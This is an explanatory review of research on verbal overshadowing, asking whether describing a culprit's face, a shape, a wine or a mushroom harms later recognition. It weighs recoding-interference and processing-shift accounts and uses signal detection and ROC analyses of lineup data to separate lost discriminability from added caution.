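Someone choosing at random would be right 12.5% of the time, so even the immediate descriptions did not clearly help readers. The late descriptions apparently led readers towards the fillers, unless something about the lineup made people less likely to choose the robber. Wilson and colleagues took the immediate and late descriptions from separate experiments, one of which recruited from a different population, so the delay may not be the only reason the descriptions differed.

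The account gives a plausible reason why late descriptions would do more harm than early ones. However, a feature that all the faces share adds the same amount to each score, so, as in the worked example, it hurts the witness only if she gives less weight to what she remembers seeing.

### Names for shapes

A single word may be enough to interfere with a visual memory. In 1932, Carmichael, Hogan and Walter studied how language affects people's drawings of shapes they have seen. Meissner and colleagues cite this as one of several early studies in which verbal labels biased memory.

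In later experiments, people learned a set of figures, then mentally rotated each one to discover something hidden in it. Chin and Schooler report that people do worse if they have named the figures, or if the figures are easy to name. Brandimonte, Schooler and Gabbino (1997), in *Attenuating Verbal Overshadowing Through Color Retrieval Cues*, reduced this harm by showing people the colour of the figure or its background again before the rotation. If a colour can help people recover the image, the name has not erased it. This supports the idea that two memories compete, as does the finding that people benefit from being warned about someone else's description.

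Brandimonte and Collina (2008) asked people to make up their own labels for figures, and found that showing them the labels again before the rotation improved their performance. This result is harder to interpret, because a reminder should have made performance worse if the label only competed with the image. They argue that the label also brought back the visual memory formed with it. That may be right, but a theory in which labels can either block an image or bring it back needs to predict when each will happen.

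These experiments also differ from an eyewitness's situation. People usually name the figures while learning them, so the names may affect what they store in the first place, whereas a witness describes the robber after he has gone.

### Do people with worse descriptions make worse identifications?

Some experiments, including Schooler's own from 1990, found no link between the quality of a description and accuracy at the lineup. He argued that poor descriptions are therefore hard to blame for the harm in those experiments.

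The missing link between accurate descriptions and success at the lineup is weaker evidence than it seems, because small experiments often fail to detect a real correlation. Meissner and colleagues found a correlation of 0.33 between the two in their first experiment. An experiment with 44 describers, like the first one in 1990, would miss a correlation of that size about four times in ten. People given the usual instructions also make few scorable errors, so their accuracy scores vary little, which makes a correlation harder to detect.

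Part of the 0.33 correlation may reflect the different instructions, which affected both descriptions and identifications. But in the second experiment, Meissner and colleagues found a correlation of 0.38 among the 60 people who wrote descriptions, who were all told to fill every line. Those who picked the right man had written 0.5 wrong details on average, and those who picked a wrong face had written 1.6.

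Even this does not show that the wrong details caused the mistakes. Someone who saw the man clearly and remembers him well will probably describe him better and recognise him more often. We would therefore expect a positive correlation between accurate description and recognition even if describing him had no effect.

The number of details is no better as a guide. In a second experiment, Handler and Frühholz showed people a video of a staged crime, asked them to describe the culprit and then had them look for him in a large set of photographs. People who gave more details were more accurate. Finger and Pezdek found the reverse. People who failed to identify the target had given more details, both correct and wrong. People may give a long description because they remember a lot or because they are willing to guess.

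A better test would randomly assign people either an accurate description or one with errors that match a particular filler, and count how often they pick that filler. Recoding interference predicts that the errors will make people more likely to pick him, and that an accurate description will reduce accuracy more when he fits it too.

If recoding interference is the cause, describing a face should harm memory for that face more than memory for other faces. In 2008, Chin and Schooler knew of no experiment that had found this, although few had compared the two directly.

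## How describing can change the way people look

According to the processing-shift explanation, describing the robber leaves the witness's memory of him intact but gets her into the habit of examining faces part by part. Schooler based this explanation on an older finding that people remember best when they think about material the same way during a test as they did when learning it. The witness originally took in the robber's face as a whole, so examining the faces in the lineup part by part makes him harder to recognize.

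In 1997, Schooler and two colleagues proposed that recalling some aspects of a face suppresses the rest. By 2002 he doubted this, because tasks that involve no recall seemed to do similar harm. He speculated instead that brain systems compete for activity, so that using language dampens the systems that process whole faces. In 2008, Chin and Schooler noted that researchers had hardly ever tried to measure the shift in processing directly, for example by checking whether people who have just described a face pay more attention to details in other pictures.

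If describing a face impairs recognition by changing how a witness looks at faces, she should also do worse at recognizing faces she never described. The quality of her description should matter little, and the effect should wear off with time or after another task gets her to look at things as a whole again.

### Harm to faces that people did not describe

In their 1997 experiments, Dodson and colleagues showed people a man's face and a woman's face and asked them to describe one of the two. Doing so made them worse at recognising both. Describing a parent's face also made people worse at recognising a stranger they had seen earlier. It seems unlikely that they confused the stranger's face with their description of a parent.

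Describing a face may also impair recognition of other objects, and vice versa. Schooler reports that in Brown and Lloyd-Jones's 2003 experiments, people who described a face became worse at recognising cars. Westerman and Larsen had earlier found that describing a car impaired recognition of a face. *When Do Words Hurt?* (Brown, Brandimonte and colleagues, 2014) mentions a study in which solving cryptic crosswords had a similar effect to describing a face.

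But these results do not fit together well. Schooler cites Westerman and Larsen as evidence that the effect does not spread from faces to cars. Lawson (2007), in *Local and global processing biases fail to influence face, object, and word recognition*, cites Brown and Lloyd-Jones as evidence that it does not spread from other objects to faces. So each pair seems to have found the effect spreading in only one direction. Lawson also cites a 2004 study by Lyle and Johnson as evidence that it does not spread from one face to another.

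Spread is still the best-supported prediction, because several laboratories have found it. But it is weaker evidence against recoding interference than Schooler assumed, because Hatano and colleagues' neural network also made more errors after receiving words for an unrelated face.

### Waiting, mazes and music

Finger (2002) repeated the usual experiment but had some people solve a maze or listen to music between describing the face and viewing the lineup. Schooler reports that either activity eliminated the harm. This suggests that the visual memory had survived, because music cannot restore a lost memory.

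The result is weaker evidence of why the harm was temporary. A maze might get people to look at things as a whole again, or it might just take their minds off what they had written. A verbal task of the same length, such as a crossword, would be a good control. If the processing shift is responsible, people who do the crossword before the lineup should still be worse at recognising the face, while people who do the maze should recover.

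Evidence is mixed on whether waiting between the description and the lineup helps. In the 2014 replication, the loss was much smaller when 20 minutes separated the two, but Dehon and colleagues found no clear protection from a 24-hour wait.

Looking at a few test faces might also be enough to break the habit, which would explain why the harm sometimes fades after one decision. *Navon processing and verbalisation* (Weston, Perfect and colleagues, 2008) lists three earlier studies, two on faces and one on the taste of wine, in which describing impaired only the first recognition decision afterwards. But Lawson points out that Brown and Lloyd-Jones (2003) found harm only in the second half of their test. The processing shift can't explain harm that first appears after many decisions.

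### Own-race, other-race and upside-down faces

People usually recognise faces of their own race better than faces of other races. One explanation is that they have had more practice with own-race faces and see them as wholes, but rely more on separate features for other faces. Turning a face upside down also makes it hard to see as a whole. If describing a face does harm by making people process its features instead of the whole, it should do less harm with other-race and upside-down faces, where people already rely more on features.

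In *Verbal vulnerability of perceptual expertise*, Fallshore and Schooler (1995) found roughly that describing a face made White participants worse at recognising White faces but not African American faces. In a later experiment, this difference shrank when the test faces were upside down.

The result for race also fits recoding interference, because someone who notices a great deal about a face loses more detail by relying on a few words about it. The upside-down test is more informative, because people had described the faces as usual and only the test changed. A witness who wrongly wrote "long nose" could still look for a long nose on an upside-down face, so under recoding interference her words should still mislead her. However, people recognise upside-down faces poorly anyway, so a description has less room to worsen their performance.

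Fallshore and Schooler also gave the descriptions to judges, who tried to pick out the faces from the words alone. For African American faces, people whose descriptions helped the judges more also recognised the faces better. There was no significant link for White faces. This supports the prediction that the quality of a description matters little when people recognise a face as a whole. But other experiments, including those by Meissner and colleagues, have found such a link for faces.

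Chin and Schooler argue that the processing-shift explanation is also compatible with a link between better descriptions and better performance, because someone who has shifted to verbal processing will do better if her description is good. That is plausible, but it means that neither a link nor its absence would count against the explanation.

### Large and small letters

If the harm comes from how people look at something, researchers should be able to cause it without asking for a description. Macrae and Lewis (2002) tried this in *Do I Know You?*, using Navon letters, which are large letters made of many copies of a different small letter, such as a large S made of small Js. Naming the large letter requires attention to the whole, and naming the small ones requires attention to the parts.

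People watched the robbery video from the 1990 experiments. Some then spent ten minutes naming large letters and others naming small letters, while a control group read aloud from a novel. Everyone then had to choose one of eight faces. Lawson reports that 83% of those who had named large letters chose the robber, compared with 60% of the controls and 30% of those who had named small letters. A change in willingness to choose can't explain these differences, because nobody could decline.

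Perfect (2003) had two groups do both letter tasks for five minutes each, in opposite orders, while a control group read a magazine. Of the people who did the large letters last, 80% were right, compared with 43% of those who did the small letters last.

These effects are surprisingly large. In the 2014 replication, describing the robber just before the lineup lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points, while naming small letters lowered it by 30 in Macrae and Lewis's experiment. The percentages and effect sizes Lawson gives for that experiment imply only about 30 people per group, so the true drop could be anywhere from about 6 to 54 points.

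Later researchers mostly found much smaller effects. Lawson describes five experiments by Brand (2004) that used letters and several other tasks to encourage attention to wholes or parts. Each had more than 70 people per group. The advantage of attending to wholes was 14, 8, 6, 4 and −1 points, and only the largest was statistically significant.

In her own three experiments, with 168 students in total, Lawson found no reliable effect of the letter tasks on recognition of faces, objects or words. In the third, she added a lineup of eight faces straight after the letter task to match the original procedure more closely. Each group had only 16 people, so she could have missed a moderate effect, but the result is hard to reconcile with gaps as large as those in the first two studies.

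Weston and colleagues directly compared naming letters with describing a face. In each of their first two experiments, 80 people studied sets of eight faces, then spent three minutes naming large letters, naming small letters, describing a different face or reading aloud. They then chose between pairs of faces. The table shows how often people chose correctly in the first test after each task.

| Experiment | Faces to choose from | Large letters | Control | Small letters | Described another face |
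|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macrae and Lewis | 8 | 83% | 60% | 30% | – |
| Perfect (last task done) | 8 | 80% | 70% | 43% | – |
| Lawson, third experiment | 8 | 63% | 38% | 69% | – |
| Weston and colleagues, first experiment | 2 | 80% | 73% | 60% | 61% |
| Weston and colleagues, second experiment | 2 | 79% | 54% | 78% | 83% |

In the first experiment by Weston and colleagues, small letters and descriptions lowered accuracy by similar amounts, as the processing shift would predict, but neither group did significantly worse than the controls. The differences nearly disappeared when the researchers averaged all four tests in each set, with every group scoring between 66% and 71%. Unlike Fallshore and Schooler, they did not detect any difference in the harm between faces of the person's own race and faces of another race.

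People who had described a face took longer to choose than the controls did (4.6 seconds versus 2.7). This fits Schooler's suggestion that describing makes people more deliberate.

In the second experiment, Weston and colleagues changed how people studied the faces. People either decided which face looked most honest, a task meant to encourage holistic processing, or concentrated on the eyes. This time, describing another face and naming small letters both seemed to improve recognition. The controls scored only 54%, when guessing would give 50%, so they may have done unusually badly. But the controls also scored 54% in a third experiment with new faces, and both letter groups again did better.

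The processing-shift account does not predict this. If the harm comes from a mismatch between how people look at a face when they learn it and how they look at it during the test, small letters should have hurt most when people had judged honesty. Baker and Reysen (2021) tested the same issue by comparing intentional and incidental learning. In *Navon Letters Affect Face Learning and Face Retrieval*, Lewis, Mills and colleagues (2009) did find that people recognised faces better when they had done the same letter task before learning the faces and before the test. Weston and colleagues had found no such benefit in their first experiment.

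Estudillo, Zheng and Wong (2022), in *Navon-induced processing biases fail to affect the recognition of whole faces*, tested separately whether naming the letters changes how people look at faces. People usually recognise a nose or mouth more easily within a whole face than on its own. If so, naming small letters should reduce that advantage and naming large letters should increase it, but neither had a detectable effect in two experiments.

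A 2019 study, *Holistic face processing is penetrable … depending on the composite design*, found that large letters increased holistic processing on one measure but not on another. Such differences may arise because "holistic processing" covers more than one ability. Leong and colleagues (2026), in *Task-specific associations between holistic processing and individual differences*, found that the tendency to fuse the halves of two faces was largely separate from two other common measures: how much worse people do when faces are upside down, and how much better they do when they see a feature within a whole face. Anyone who proposes that describing switches off holistic processing therefore needs to specify which of these abilities describing affects.

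When letters do affect recognition, the reason may have little to do with describing. Hills and Lewis (2009), in *A spatial frequency account of the detriment that local processing of Navon letters*, suggest that staring at small letters produces a visual after-effect. They found that people recognised blurred faces better after small letters than after large ones. A general habit of looking at parts should not help with blurred faces, which have little fine detail.

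The letter experiments are therefore poor evidence for the processing shift. They don't refute it either, because describing a face for five minutes might change how people look at faces even if naming letters does not.

### Tests in which looking at parts should help

The processing shift also predicts that describing should help when the test requires attention to parts. Lawson cites an experiment by Halberstadt (2005) in which describing a face made people worse at recognising the whole face but better at recognising its individual features.

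Brown and colleagues found a similar reversal with simple line figures. Students memorised four figures and then either described each one from memory for up to 40 seconds or repeated clapping patterns. In one experiment they had to tell each figure from others that differed in a single line or measurement, and in another they had to tell it from copies of a different size.

| Figures | Test | No description | Description |
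|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to name | Find the right detail | 56% | 85% |
| Easy to name | Find the right size | 75% | 30% |
| Hard to name | Find the right detail | 90% | 86% |
| Hard to name | Find the right size | 38% | 31% |

For figures that were easy to name, describing them raised accuracy by 29 points on the test of details but lowered it by 45 points on the test of size. Brown and colleagues argue that people who silently name a figure while learning it tend to remember its overall form, and that describing it later turns their attention to its parts. This could also explain why describing made little difference for the hard-to-name figures, which people had probably learned part by part.

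Recoding interference can also explain much of this pattern. A description of lines and angles contains useful information about details but usually none about size, so someone who relied on her description would do well on a test of details and badly on a test of size.

### Can both explanations be right?

The two explanations are compatible. A witness who writes "long nose" about a man with an ordinary one may create a misleading memory and also start to pay more attention to noses. Each problem would then make the other worse, because she would be focusing on the feature she misdescribed. Schooler himself accepts that recoding interference may operate in some cases, such as the experiments with easily named figures.

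The processing shift probably contributes to the harm. It explains three findings more naturally than recoding interference does: the effect of describing a parent's face, the recovery after doing a maze or listening to music, and the results with upside-down faces. But most of this evidence comes from a few small experiments, and the large 2014 replication tested none of these predictions.

Researchers could estimate the two contributions by asking some people to describe the robber, some to describe a different man, and some to describe nobody. Suppose that 60% of those who describe nobody pick the robber, compared with 50% of those who describe the other man and 44% of those who describe the robber. Then 10 points of the loss would come from a general effect of describing, and another 6 from describing the robber's face in particular. An 80% chance of detecting the 6-point difference would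 require about 1,100 people per group, far more than any of the experiments that tested whether the effect spreads among faces appear to have used.

The 10-point loss could still come from interference by unrelated words, as in the Hatano network. To rule that out, researchers could test whether describing the other man makes people better at recognising the robber's nose or mouth on its own. A processing shift should have this effect, whereas words about another man's face contain no information that would help.

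## Whether describing weakens memory or makes people reluctant to choose

According to both the recoding interference and processing shift explanations, describing the robber makes a witness worse at telling him from other people. But most experiments count only correct identifications from lineups that include the robber, and these also become rarer when witnesses are more cautious about choosing. To tell whether describing him impairs recognition or makes witnesses more cautious, we also need to know how often the same people would pick an innocent suspect.

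In the late-description results from the 2014 replication, 54% of controls and 38% of describers picked the robber. The replication had no lineups without the robber, so these results can't show whether describing weakened memory or only made people more cautious. *The Effects of Verbal Descriptions on Eyewitness Memory* (Mickes, 2016) illustrates this with invented figures for such lineups. If 2% of controls and 6% of describers would have picked an innocent suspect, describing made people much worse at telling the guilty from the innocent. If the figures were 2% and 0.7%, describers were just as good at this as controls and only more cautious.

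### Measuring discriminability and caution separately

Signal detection theory assumes that each face gives the witness a feeling of match of varying strength. The strength follows a bell curve for innocent people and another, centred higher, for the culprit. Discriminability (d′) is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. The criterion (c) is a point on the same scale, measured from the midpoint between the two centres.

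Let H be the proportion of people who pick the culprit when he is there, and F the proportion who pick an innocent suspect when he is not. Then:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. A higher c means more caution.

*Lineup identification in young and older witnesses* (Holdstock, Dalton and colleagues, 2022) provides data for testing this. The researchers tested 1,000 adults aged 18 to 30 and 1,000 aged 60 or over online. Everyone watched a video of a man stealing a handbag from a parked car, then solved anagrams for 20 minutes. Half then spent five minutes describing the thief, while the others listed countries and capitals. Everyone went straight on to a lineup of six faces, and the thief was in half of the lineups. No filler was designated as an innocent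 suspect, so the researchers estimated how often one would be picked by taking the proportion of people who chose anyone from a lineup without the thief and dividing it by six.

Among the young adults, correct identifications fell from 0.604 to 0.44 after describing, and estimated false identifications fell from 0.056 to 0.031.

- For controls, d′ = 0.26 − (−1.59) = 1.85, and c = −(0.26 − 1.59)/2 = 0.66.
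- For describers, d′ = −0.15 − (−1.87) = 1.72, and c = −(−0.15 − 1.87)/2 = 1.01.

Discriminability fell slightly, while the criterion rose by about a third of a standard deviation.

These formulas only approximate a lineup because they suit a test in which people see one face and answer yes or no. In a lineup, witnesses also have to distinguish the culprit from five fillers. A single pair of rates measures performance at only one level of caution.

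A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows accuracy at many levels of willingness to choose. Researchers ask people how confident they are, then plot correct against false identifications, counting only the most confident choices at first and adding less confident ones step by step. If describing only makes people more cautious, their results move down along the same curve. If it lowers discriminability, their results fall on a lower curve, with fewer correct identifications for the same rate of false ones. Researchers then compare the areas under the two groups' curves. A more cautious group's curve stops earlier, so they usually compare only the area over the range both groups reach, called the partial area.

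Holdstock and colleagues found partial areas under the ROC curve of 0.0160 for young controls and 0.0114 for young describers (p = 0.45). Among older adults, the areas were 0.0068 for controls and 0.0053 for describers (p = 0.37). Neither difference was statistically significant, and the researchers concluded that describing had changed people's criterion for choosing, not their discriminability.

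They also point out that "criterion" may be a misleading word for what changed. Describing the thief may make people demand a stronger match, or it may make every face, including the thief's, feel like a slightly worse match. Both would produce the same choices, so the data can't show whether the describers were reluctant in any ordinary sense.

### Experiments that remove the option to decline

Clare and Lewandowsky (2004), in *Verbalizing facial memory*, were the first to make a strong case that describing a face makes people more reluctant to choose. In their first experiment, people could answer "not present", and those who had described the culprit were less willing to pick anyone, whether or not he was in the lineup. This made them less accurate when he was there but more accurate when he was not. In the second experiment, everyone had to choose a face, and describing had no effect.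 A third experiment gave much the same results.

This is what we would expect if describing only moves the criterion. But Chin and Schooler list other experiments, including Fallshore and Schooler's from 1995, in which describing made people less accurate even when they had to choose, which caution cannot explain. Wilson and colleagues also note that one group of describers in Clare and Lewandowsky's first experiment had a lower d′ than the controls, although Clare and Lewandowsky concentrated on the criterion.

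Two later studies also suggest that caution is not the whole explanation. Smith and Flowe (2015), in *ROC analysis of the verbal overshadowing effect*, found lower discriminability in people who gave a standard description than in people who gave none. Dehon and colleagues found that when the target was in the lineup, describers were more likely than controls to pick nobody, as we would expect from caution. But they concluded that a criterion shift only partly fitted their results, and they favoured a processing shift because they found no link between what people wrote and how accurately they chose.

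### The mistakes people made in the 2014 replication

The errors in the replication are also relevant, because a more cautious witness should pick fewer wrong faces. Alogna and colleagues found that among people who failed to pick the robber, those who had described him were more likely than controls to answer "not present" and less likely to pick a filler. They considered both caution and a distorted memory as possible reasons.

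We can also add up the counts from all the laboratories and compare them with a simple model of the kind Wilson and colleagues later fitted to their own data. The model assumes that the witness picks the face that feels like the strongest match, as long as the strength of that match exceeds her criterion. The table shows the results of the late-description study alongside what the model predicts if describing changed only one thing.

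| Late-description study | Picked the robber | Picked a wrong face | Answered "not present" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls (1,026 people) | 54% | 25% | 21% |
| Describers (1,029 people) | 38% | 25% | 37% |
| Model: describing only raises the criterion | 46% | 17% | 37% |
| Model: describing only lowers discriminability | 38% | 31% | 30% |

The describers' results fall between the two predictions. Extra caution would explain the rise in "not present" answers, but it should also have reduced the number of wrong faces chosen, which stayed the same. In this model, caution accounts for about half of the 16-point loss and lower discriminability for the other half.

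In the early-description study, controls picked the robber 55% of the time and a wrong face 26% of the time. If describing only made people more reluctant to choose, the model predicts 51% and 22% for the describers, which is what the laboratories found. So the small drop in correct identifications may not involve any damage to memory.

Mickes took the same contrast between the two studies as a hint that discriminability falls only when people describe the face late. But the calculation depends on the model's assumption that all the fillers are equally similar to the robber. Target-absent lineups provide more direct evidence.

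### Adding target-absent lineups

Wilson and colleagues repeated both versions of the experiment with the original robbery video, but left the robber out of about half of the tests. Their first two experiments used lineups of six people, and the other two used a *showup*, in which the witness sees one person and says whether he is the culprit. A showup is a true yes/no test, so the simple formulas fit it well.

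| Experiment | Correct identifications (control, described) | False identifications (control, described) | Area under the ROC curve (control, described) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lineup, early description | 49%, 52% | 11%, 9% | 0.153, 0.183 (p = 0.23) |
| Lineup, late description | 62%, 38% | 9%, 7% | 0.155, 0.096 (p = 0.002) |
| Showup, early description | 65%, 57% | 29%, 18% | 0.735, 0.756 (p = 0.48) |
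| Showup, late description | 68%, 43% | 25%, 17% | 0.77, 0.70 (p = 0.02) |

Describers made fewer false identifications in all four experiments, so describing seems to make people more cautious regardless of when they do it. Only late descriptions also lowered discriminability. For the late showup, d′ fell from about 1.14 to 0.78.

Wilson and colleagues explain the difference with the diagnostic-feature account, in which late descriptions contain fewer of the details that set the robber apart. They acknowledge that the difference could also arise because people rely less on a description they wrote 20 minutes earlier than on one they have just finished.

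### Why the 2018 and 2022 results differ

Holdstock and colleagues used the late schedule, the same writing instructions and a similar lineup, so they should have found the same loss of discriminability that Wilson and colleagues found.

The last row of the table below compares the groups at equal rates of false identification. If we count only the controls in the 2018 experiment who rated their confidence at 4 or more out of 7, their false identification rate is 7%, the same as for all the describers. At that rate, 57% of the controls correctly identified the robber, compared with 38% of the describers. For the 2022 groups, the control figure is interpolated between two confidence levels.

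| | 2018, late lineup | 2022, young adults | 2022, older adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 770, average age 28 | 1,000, aged 18–30 | 1,000, aged 60–89 |
| Video | 44-second bank robbery from 1990 | 25-second theft by a man of 49 | same as for young adults |
| Photographs available as fillers | 7 | 36 | 36 |
| Correct identifications (control, described) | 62%, 38% | 60%, 44% | 37%, 20% |
| False identifications (control, described) | 9%, 7% | 5.6%, 3.1% | 6.1%, 3.6% |
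| d′ (control, described) | 1.65, 1.17 | 1.85, 1.72 | 1.21, 0.96 |
| c (control, described) | 0.52, 0.89 | 0.66, 1.01 | 0.94, 1.32 |
| Correct identifications at equal false rates | 57%, 38% | 52%, 44% | 28%, 20% |

The criterion rose by almost the same amount in all three groups. The results differ only in discriminability, and by less than the significance tests suggest. At equal false identification rates, describing lowered performance by about 8 points, give or take about 10, in each of the 2022 groups, and by 19 points, give or take 12, in the 2018 group. Those ranges overlap, so chance could account for the whole difference between the studies.

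The 2022 results are therefore compatible with no loss of discriminability from describing, but also with a loss like the one in 2018. By their best estimates, about half of the drop in correct identifications came from caution and half from poorer discriminability, as in the replication.

The difference may still be real. Wilson and colleagues used the 1990 robber and fillers, and the late descriptions of that robber seem to have fitted some of the fillers better than they fitted him. Relying on the description would have done less harm with the handbag thief if people could describe him more distinctively, or if his fillers matched the descriptions less well. Counting the distinguishing words in the 2022 descriptions, as Wilson and colleagues did for theirs, would be an easy way to check this.

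Age is a less likely explanation. Older adults recognised the thief less well whether or not they described him, but describing him affected them much as it affected younger adults.

Each of these studies depends on a single man's face, so a better experiment would use many culprits, each with his own set of fillers. It would need roughly 2,000 people in each group, four times as many as in 2022, to have an 80% chance of detecting an 8-point loss at equal false identification rates. It could also randomly assign some people to a lineup with no "not present" option.

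Some newer studies can't answer this question. In *No verbal overshadowing in aphantasia*, 61 people who lack mental imagery showed no harm from describing, while 70 other people did. The harm may require a mental image for the words to interfere with, but the researchers say they still need to separate discriminability from response bias.

### What a court should make of it

Suppose that police show lineups to 1,000 witnesses whose suspect is guilty and 1,000 whose suspect is innocent. At the rates for young adults in 2022, describing the culprit beforehand would lead to 164 fewer correct identifications and 25 fewer false ones. If describing only makes witnesses more cautious, police could in principle get the same result by telling them to choose only when they are surer, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how much worse it is to accuse an innocent person than to miss a guilty one.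 If discriminability also falls, some correct identifications are lost without protecting more innocent people, and police have a stronger reason to avoid asking for a description just before a lineup.

A judge or juror must decide how much weight to give an identification the witness has already made. Mickes and Wixted (2015), in *On the Applied Implications of the "Verbal Overshadowing Effect"*, warned that even if describing impairs memory, an identification made after a description might deserve either less weight or more. A witness with a poorer memory can still be right most of the time when she makes a choice, provided she chooses only when she is very sure. They advised psychologists to say nothing to the legal system about the effect until experiments had included innocent suspects.

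The later experiments provide the missing figures. The table is based on the assumptions that half of all suspects are guilty and that the suspect does not stand out in the lineup.

| | Chance that an identified suspect is guilty | Chance that the suspect is innocent if the witness answers "not present" |
|---|---|---|
| 2018, late lineup, no description | 88% | 70% |
| 2018, late lineup, after describing | 85% | 58% |
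| 2022, young adults, no description | 92% | 69% |
| 2022, young adults, after describing | 93% | 64% |

An identification was about as likely to be correct after a description as without one, and confidence was a much better guide to its accuracy. In the 2018 lineup experiment, suspect identifications made with high confidence were correct 95% of the time without a description and 91% with one, a difference that was not statistically significant. Holdstock and colleagues also found that confident identifications were highly accurate in both age groups. Decision speed is a less dependable guide, because fast choices were more accurate among young adults in the control group but not reliably so among those who had described the thief.

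Describing the culprit weakened the evidence more when the witness picked nobody from the lineup. A guilty suspect's lawyer may point out that the witness looked at his client and answered "not present". That answer is weaker evidence of his innocence if she had just spent five minutes describing the culprit, whether describing made her more cautious or less able to recognise him. These figures apply only to lineups held immediately after the description.

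## Experts who perceive more than they can say

According to the *vocabulary-gap hypothesis*, verbal overshadowing most affects people who perceive much more than they can put into words. Suppose red wines differ in ten qualities. A novice notices two and can name both, a regular drinker notices eight but can name only three, and a wine merchant notices nine and can name eight. If describing a wine makes them rely on only the qualities they can name, the novice loses nothing, the merchant loses one quality and the regular drinker loses five.

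The hypothesis is that perceptual skill makes people more vulnerable to verbal overshadowing and that a good vocabulary protects them. An experiment can support one of these claims without supporting the other.

The first claim came from research on faces. Fallshore and Schooler, for example, found that describing a face did more harm to recognition when the face was of the viewer's own race, the kind people usually recognise best. Chin and Schooler also cite a 1998 study by Ryan and Schooler, in which describing a face did the most harm to people who were good at recognising faces but had low grades at school or college. Ryan and Schooler used grades as a measure of verbal ability, but they are a crude one, since someone with excellent marks in chemistry may still be poor at describing faces.

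### Three groups of wine drinkers

Wine is a better subject for testing the hypothesis because many people drink it for years without learning how professionals talk about it. In *The Misremembrance of Wines Past*, Melcher and Schooler (1996) divided 107 adults into three groups. Novices drank red wine less than once a month. Regular drinkers drank it at least monthly but had little or no formal training. Experts had taken several wine seminars or worked in the trade.

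Participants spent a minute tasting a red wine from an opaque cup. For the next four minutes, some described it in enough detail for someone else to pick it out, while the others did a crossword. They then tasted four wines, including the first one, and rated from 1 to 7 how sure they were that each was the first one. The score was the rating for the right wine minus the average rating for the other three. Someone who gave the right wine a 6 and the others 2, 3 and 4 would score 3, and someone who couldn't tell them apart would score about 0.

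| | Novices | Regular drinkers | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 39 | 43 | 25 |
| Times they drank red wine per month | less than 1 | 7.0 | 10.1 |
| Wine knowledge (out of 4) | 1.1 | 1.9 | 3.8 |
| Effect of describing the first wine | gain, not quite significant (p = 0.07) | significant loss | almost none |

Among people who did the crossword, regular drinkers recognised the wine about as well as experts, and both groups did better than novices. Only the regular drinkers did worse after describing it. Their loss was about three-quarters of a standard deviation, which means the average describer scored below roughly three-quarters of the regular drinkers who did the crossword. The 95% interval runs from about 0.1 to 1.4 standard deviations, so the true loss could be very small or very large.

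The contrast between novices and regular drinkers is unlikely to be due to chance, and it supports the claim about perceptual skill. But part of the contrast comes from the novices' improvement, which Melcher and Schooler did not predict. They suggest that novices focused on one or two obvious qualities, such as bitterness, and that writing about these qualities helped novices remember them.

The experts' result is much less informative because each condition had only about 12 experts. The margin of error is about 0.8 standard deviations, so describing could have harmed the experts' judgment as much as it harmed the regular drinkers'. The experiment therefore does not show that vocabulary protects people from this effect.

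The experts did describe the wines differently. One wrote "slightly herbal on the front palate; a touch of red cherry fruit", while a novice compared a wine to olive juice. Experts used more than twice as many formal wine terms as regular drinkers and wrote shorter descriptions. Lawless had earlier found that experts were better than novices at matching white wines to other experts' descriptions, so experts' vocabulary seems to convey information about the wine.

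The knowledge test is a weaker measure of vocabulary. It had only three questions, and only one, on the difference between aroma and bouquet, was about the language of tasting. The other two asked for the colour of most German wine and the main grape in red Bordeaux.

Among people who described the wine, those who scored higher on the quiz recognised it better. Among those who did the crossword, the people who drank red wine most often recognised it better. Melcher and Schooler took this as a sign that describing a wine makes people rely on what they know about wine instead of what they tasted. They may be right, but after they separated the effects of knowledge and drinking, the differences in the correlations between the two conditions were small enough to be due to chance.

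Everyone then repeated the task with different wines, and this time describing made no significant difference. The regular drinkers who wrote descriptions improved by 2.8 points, although their descriptions had not noticeably changed. Their vocabulary can't have improved enough in so short a time to explain this. They may have tasted the second wine differently because they knew they would have to describe and then recognise it. If so, a vocabulary gap does harm only when people don't expect to be asked for a description.

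It is also unclear who belonged in each group. *Speaking of Wine* (Melcher and Schooler, 1995), an earlier account of the same experiment, reports statistics that imply 47 regular drinkers instead of 43, and 37 novices instead of 39. The harm to regular drinkers was significant either way, but when groups are this small, researchers should define them before seeing the results.

In 2008, Hughson and Boakes published a similar experiment with novices and more experienced drinkers. The experienced drinkers again recognised wines better overall, but this time both groups did better after describing them. This is the most direct evidence against the hypothesis, because describing the wines helped the people the hypothesis predicted it would harm.

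A crossword may not be a neutral control task, since solving cryptic crosswords has impaired face recognition in other research. If crosswords also impair memory for wine, comparing describers with people who did one will make describing look less harmful than it is. That might explain why describing seemed to help in one experiment, but not why Melcher and Schooler found harm with a crossword as their control.

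### Training people on mushrooms

People who drink wine regularly may differ from those who don't in age, income or interest in food. To rule out such differences, Melcher and Schooler trained students in an unfamiliar subject, mushrooms, for a study published in 2004.

One group practised perception by sorting roughly 300 photographs of mushrooms into categories for about 40 minutes. They learned after each choice whether it was right, but nobody taught them any terms. A second group watched a 35-minute lecture about the parts of a mushroom and the words for them. A third had no training. Everyone then saw a mushroom for ten seconds and spent three minutes either describing it or listing US states and cities. Finally, they tried to pick out the same kind of mushroom, shown in a different photograph, from a set of six.

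The table shows three of the comparisons, again for the first test only.

| Experiment and training | Right without describing | Right after describing |
|---|---|---|
| First, sorting photographs | 42% | 27% |
| First, lecture | 47% | 37% |
| Second, lecture with more pressure to take notes | 33% | 54% |

In the first experiment, describing lowered accuracy by 15 percentage points among people who had trained by sorting photographs, while those without training did slightly better after describing. Melcher and Schooler report the 15-point drop as highly significant (p < 0.001). But the photograph-sorting group had only 143 people, and a simple comparison of the two percentages gives a p-value of about 0.06. The effect of describing also did not differ significantly between the three kinds of training.

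The second experiment, with 235 students, used more sorting practice. This time the effect of describing depended on the training (p = 0.03), and the harm was clearest among the students who had become best at sorting. This is the best evidence that perceptual skill makes people more vulnerable, because the researchers assigned the training at random.

The lecture produced contradictory results. In the first experiment, people who had watched it seemed to do worse after describing the mushroom, and in the second they seemed to do better, though neither difference was quite significant. Melcher and Schooler attribute the change to note-taking, because they had pressed the second group harder to take notes and that group's notes were better. Yet that group averaged only 0.75 points higher on a 25-point quiz. Part of the apparent benefit in the second experiment also comes from the people who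 did not describe the mushroom, who scored 14 points lower than those in the first.

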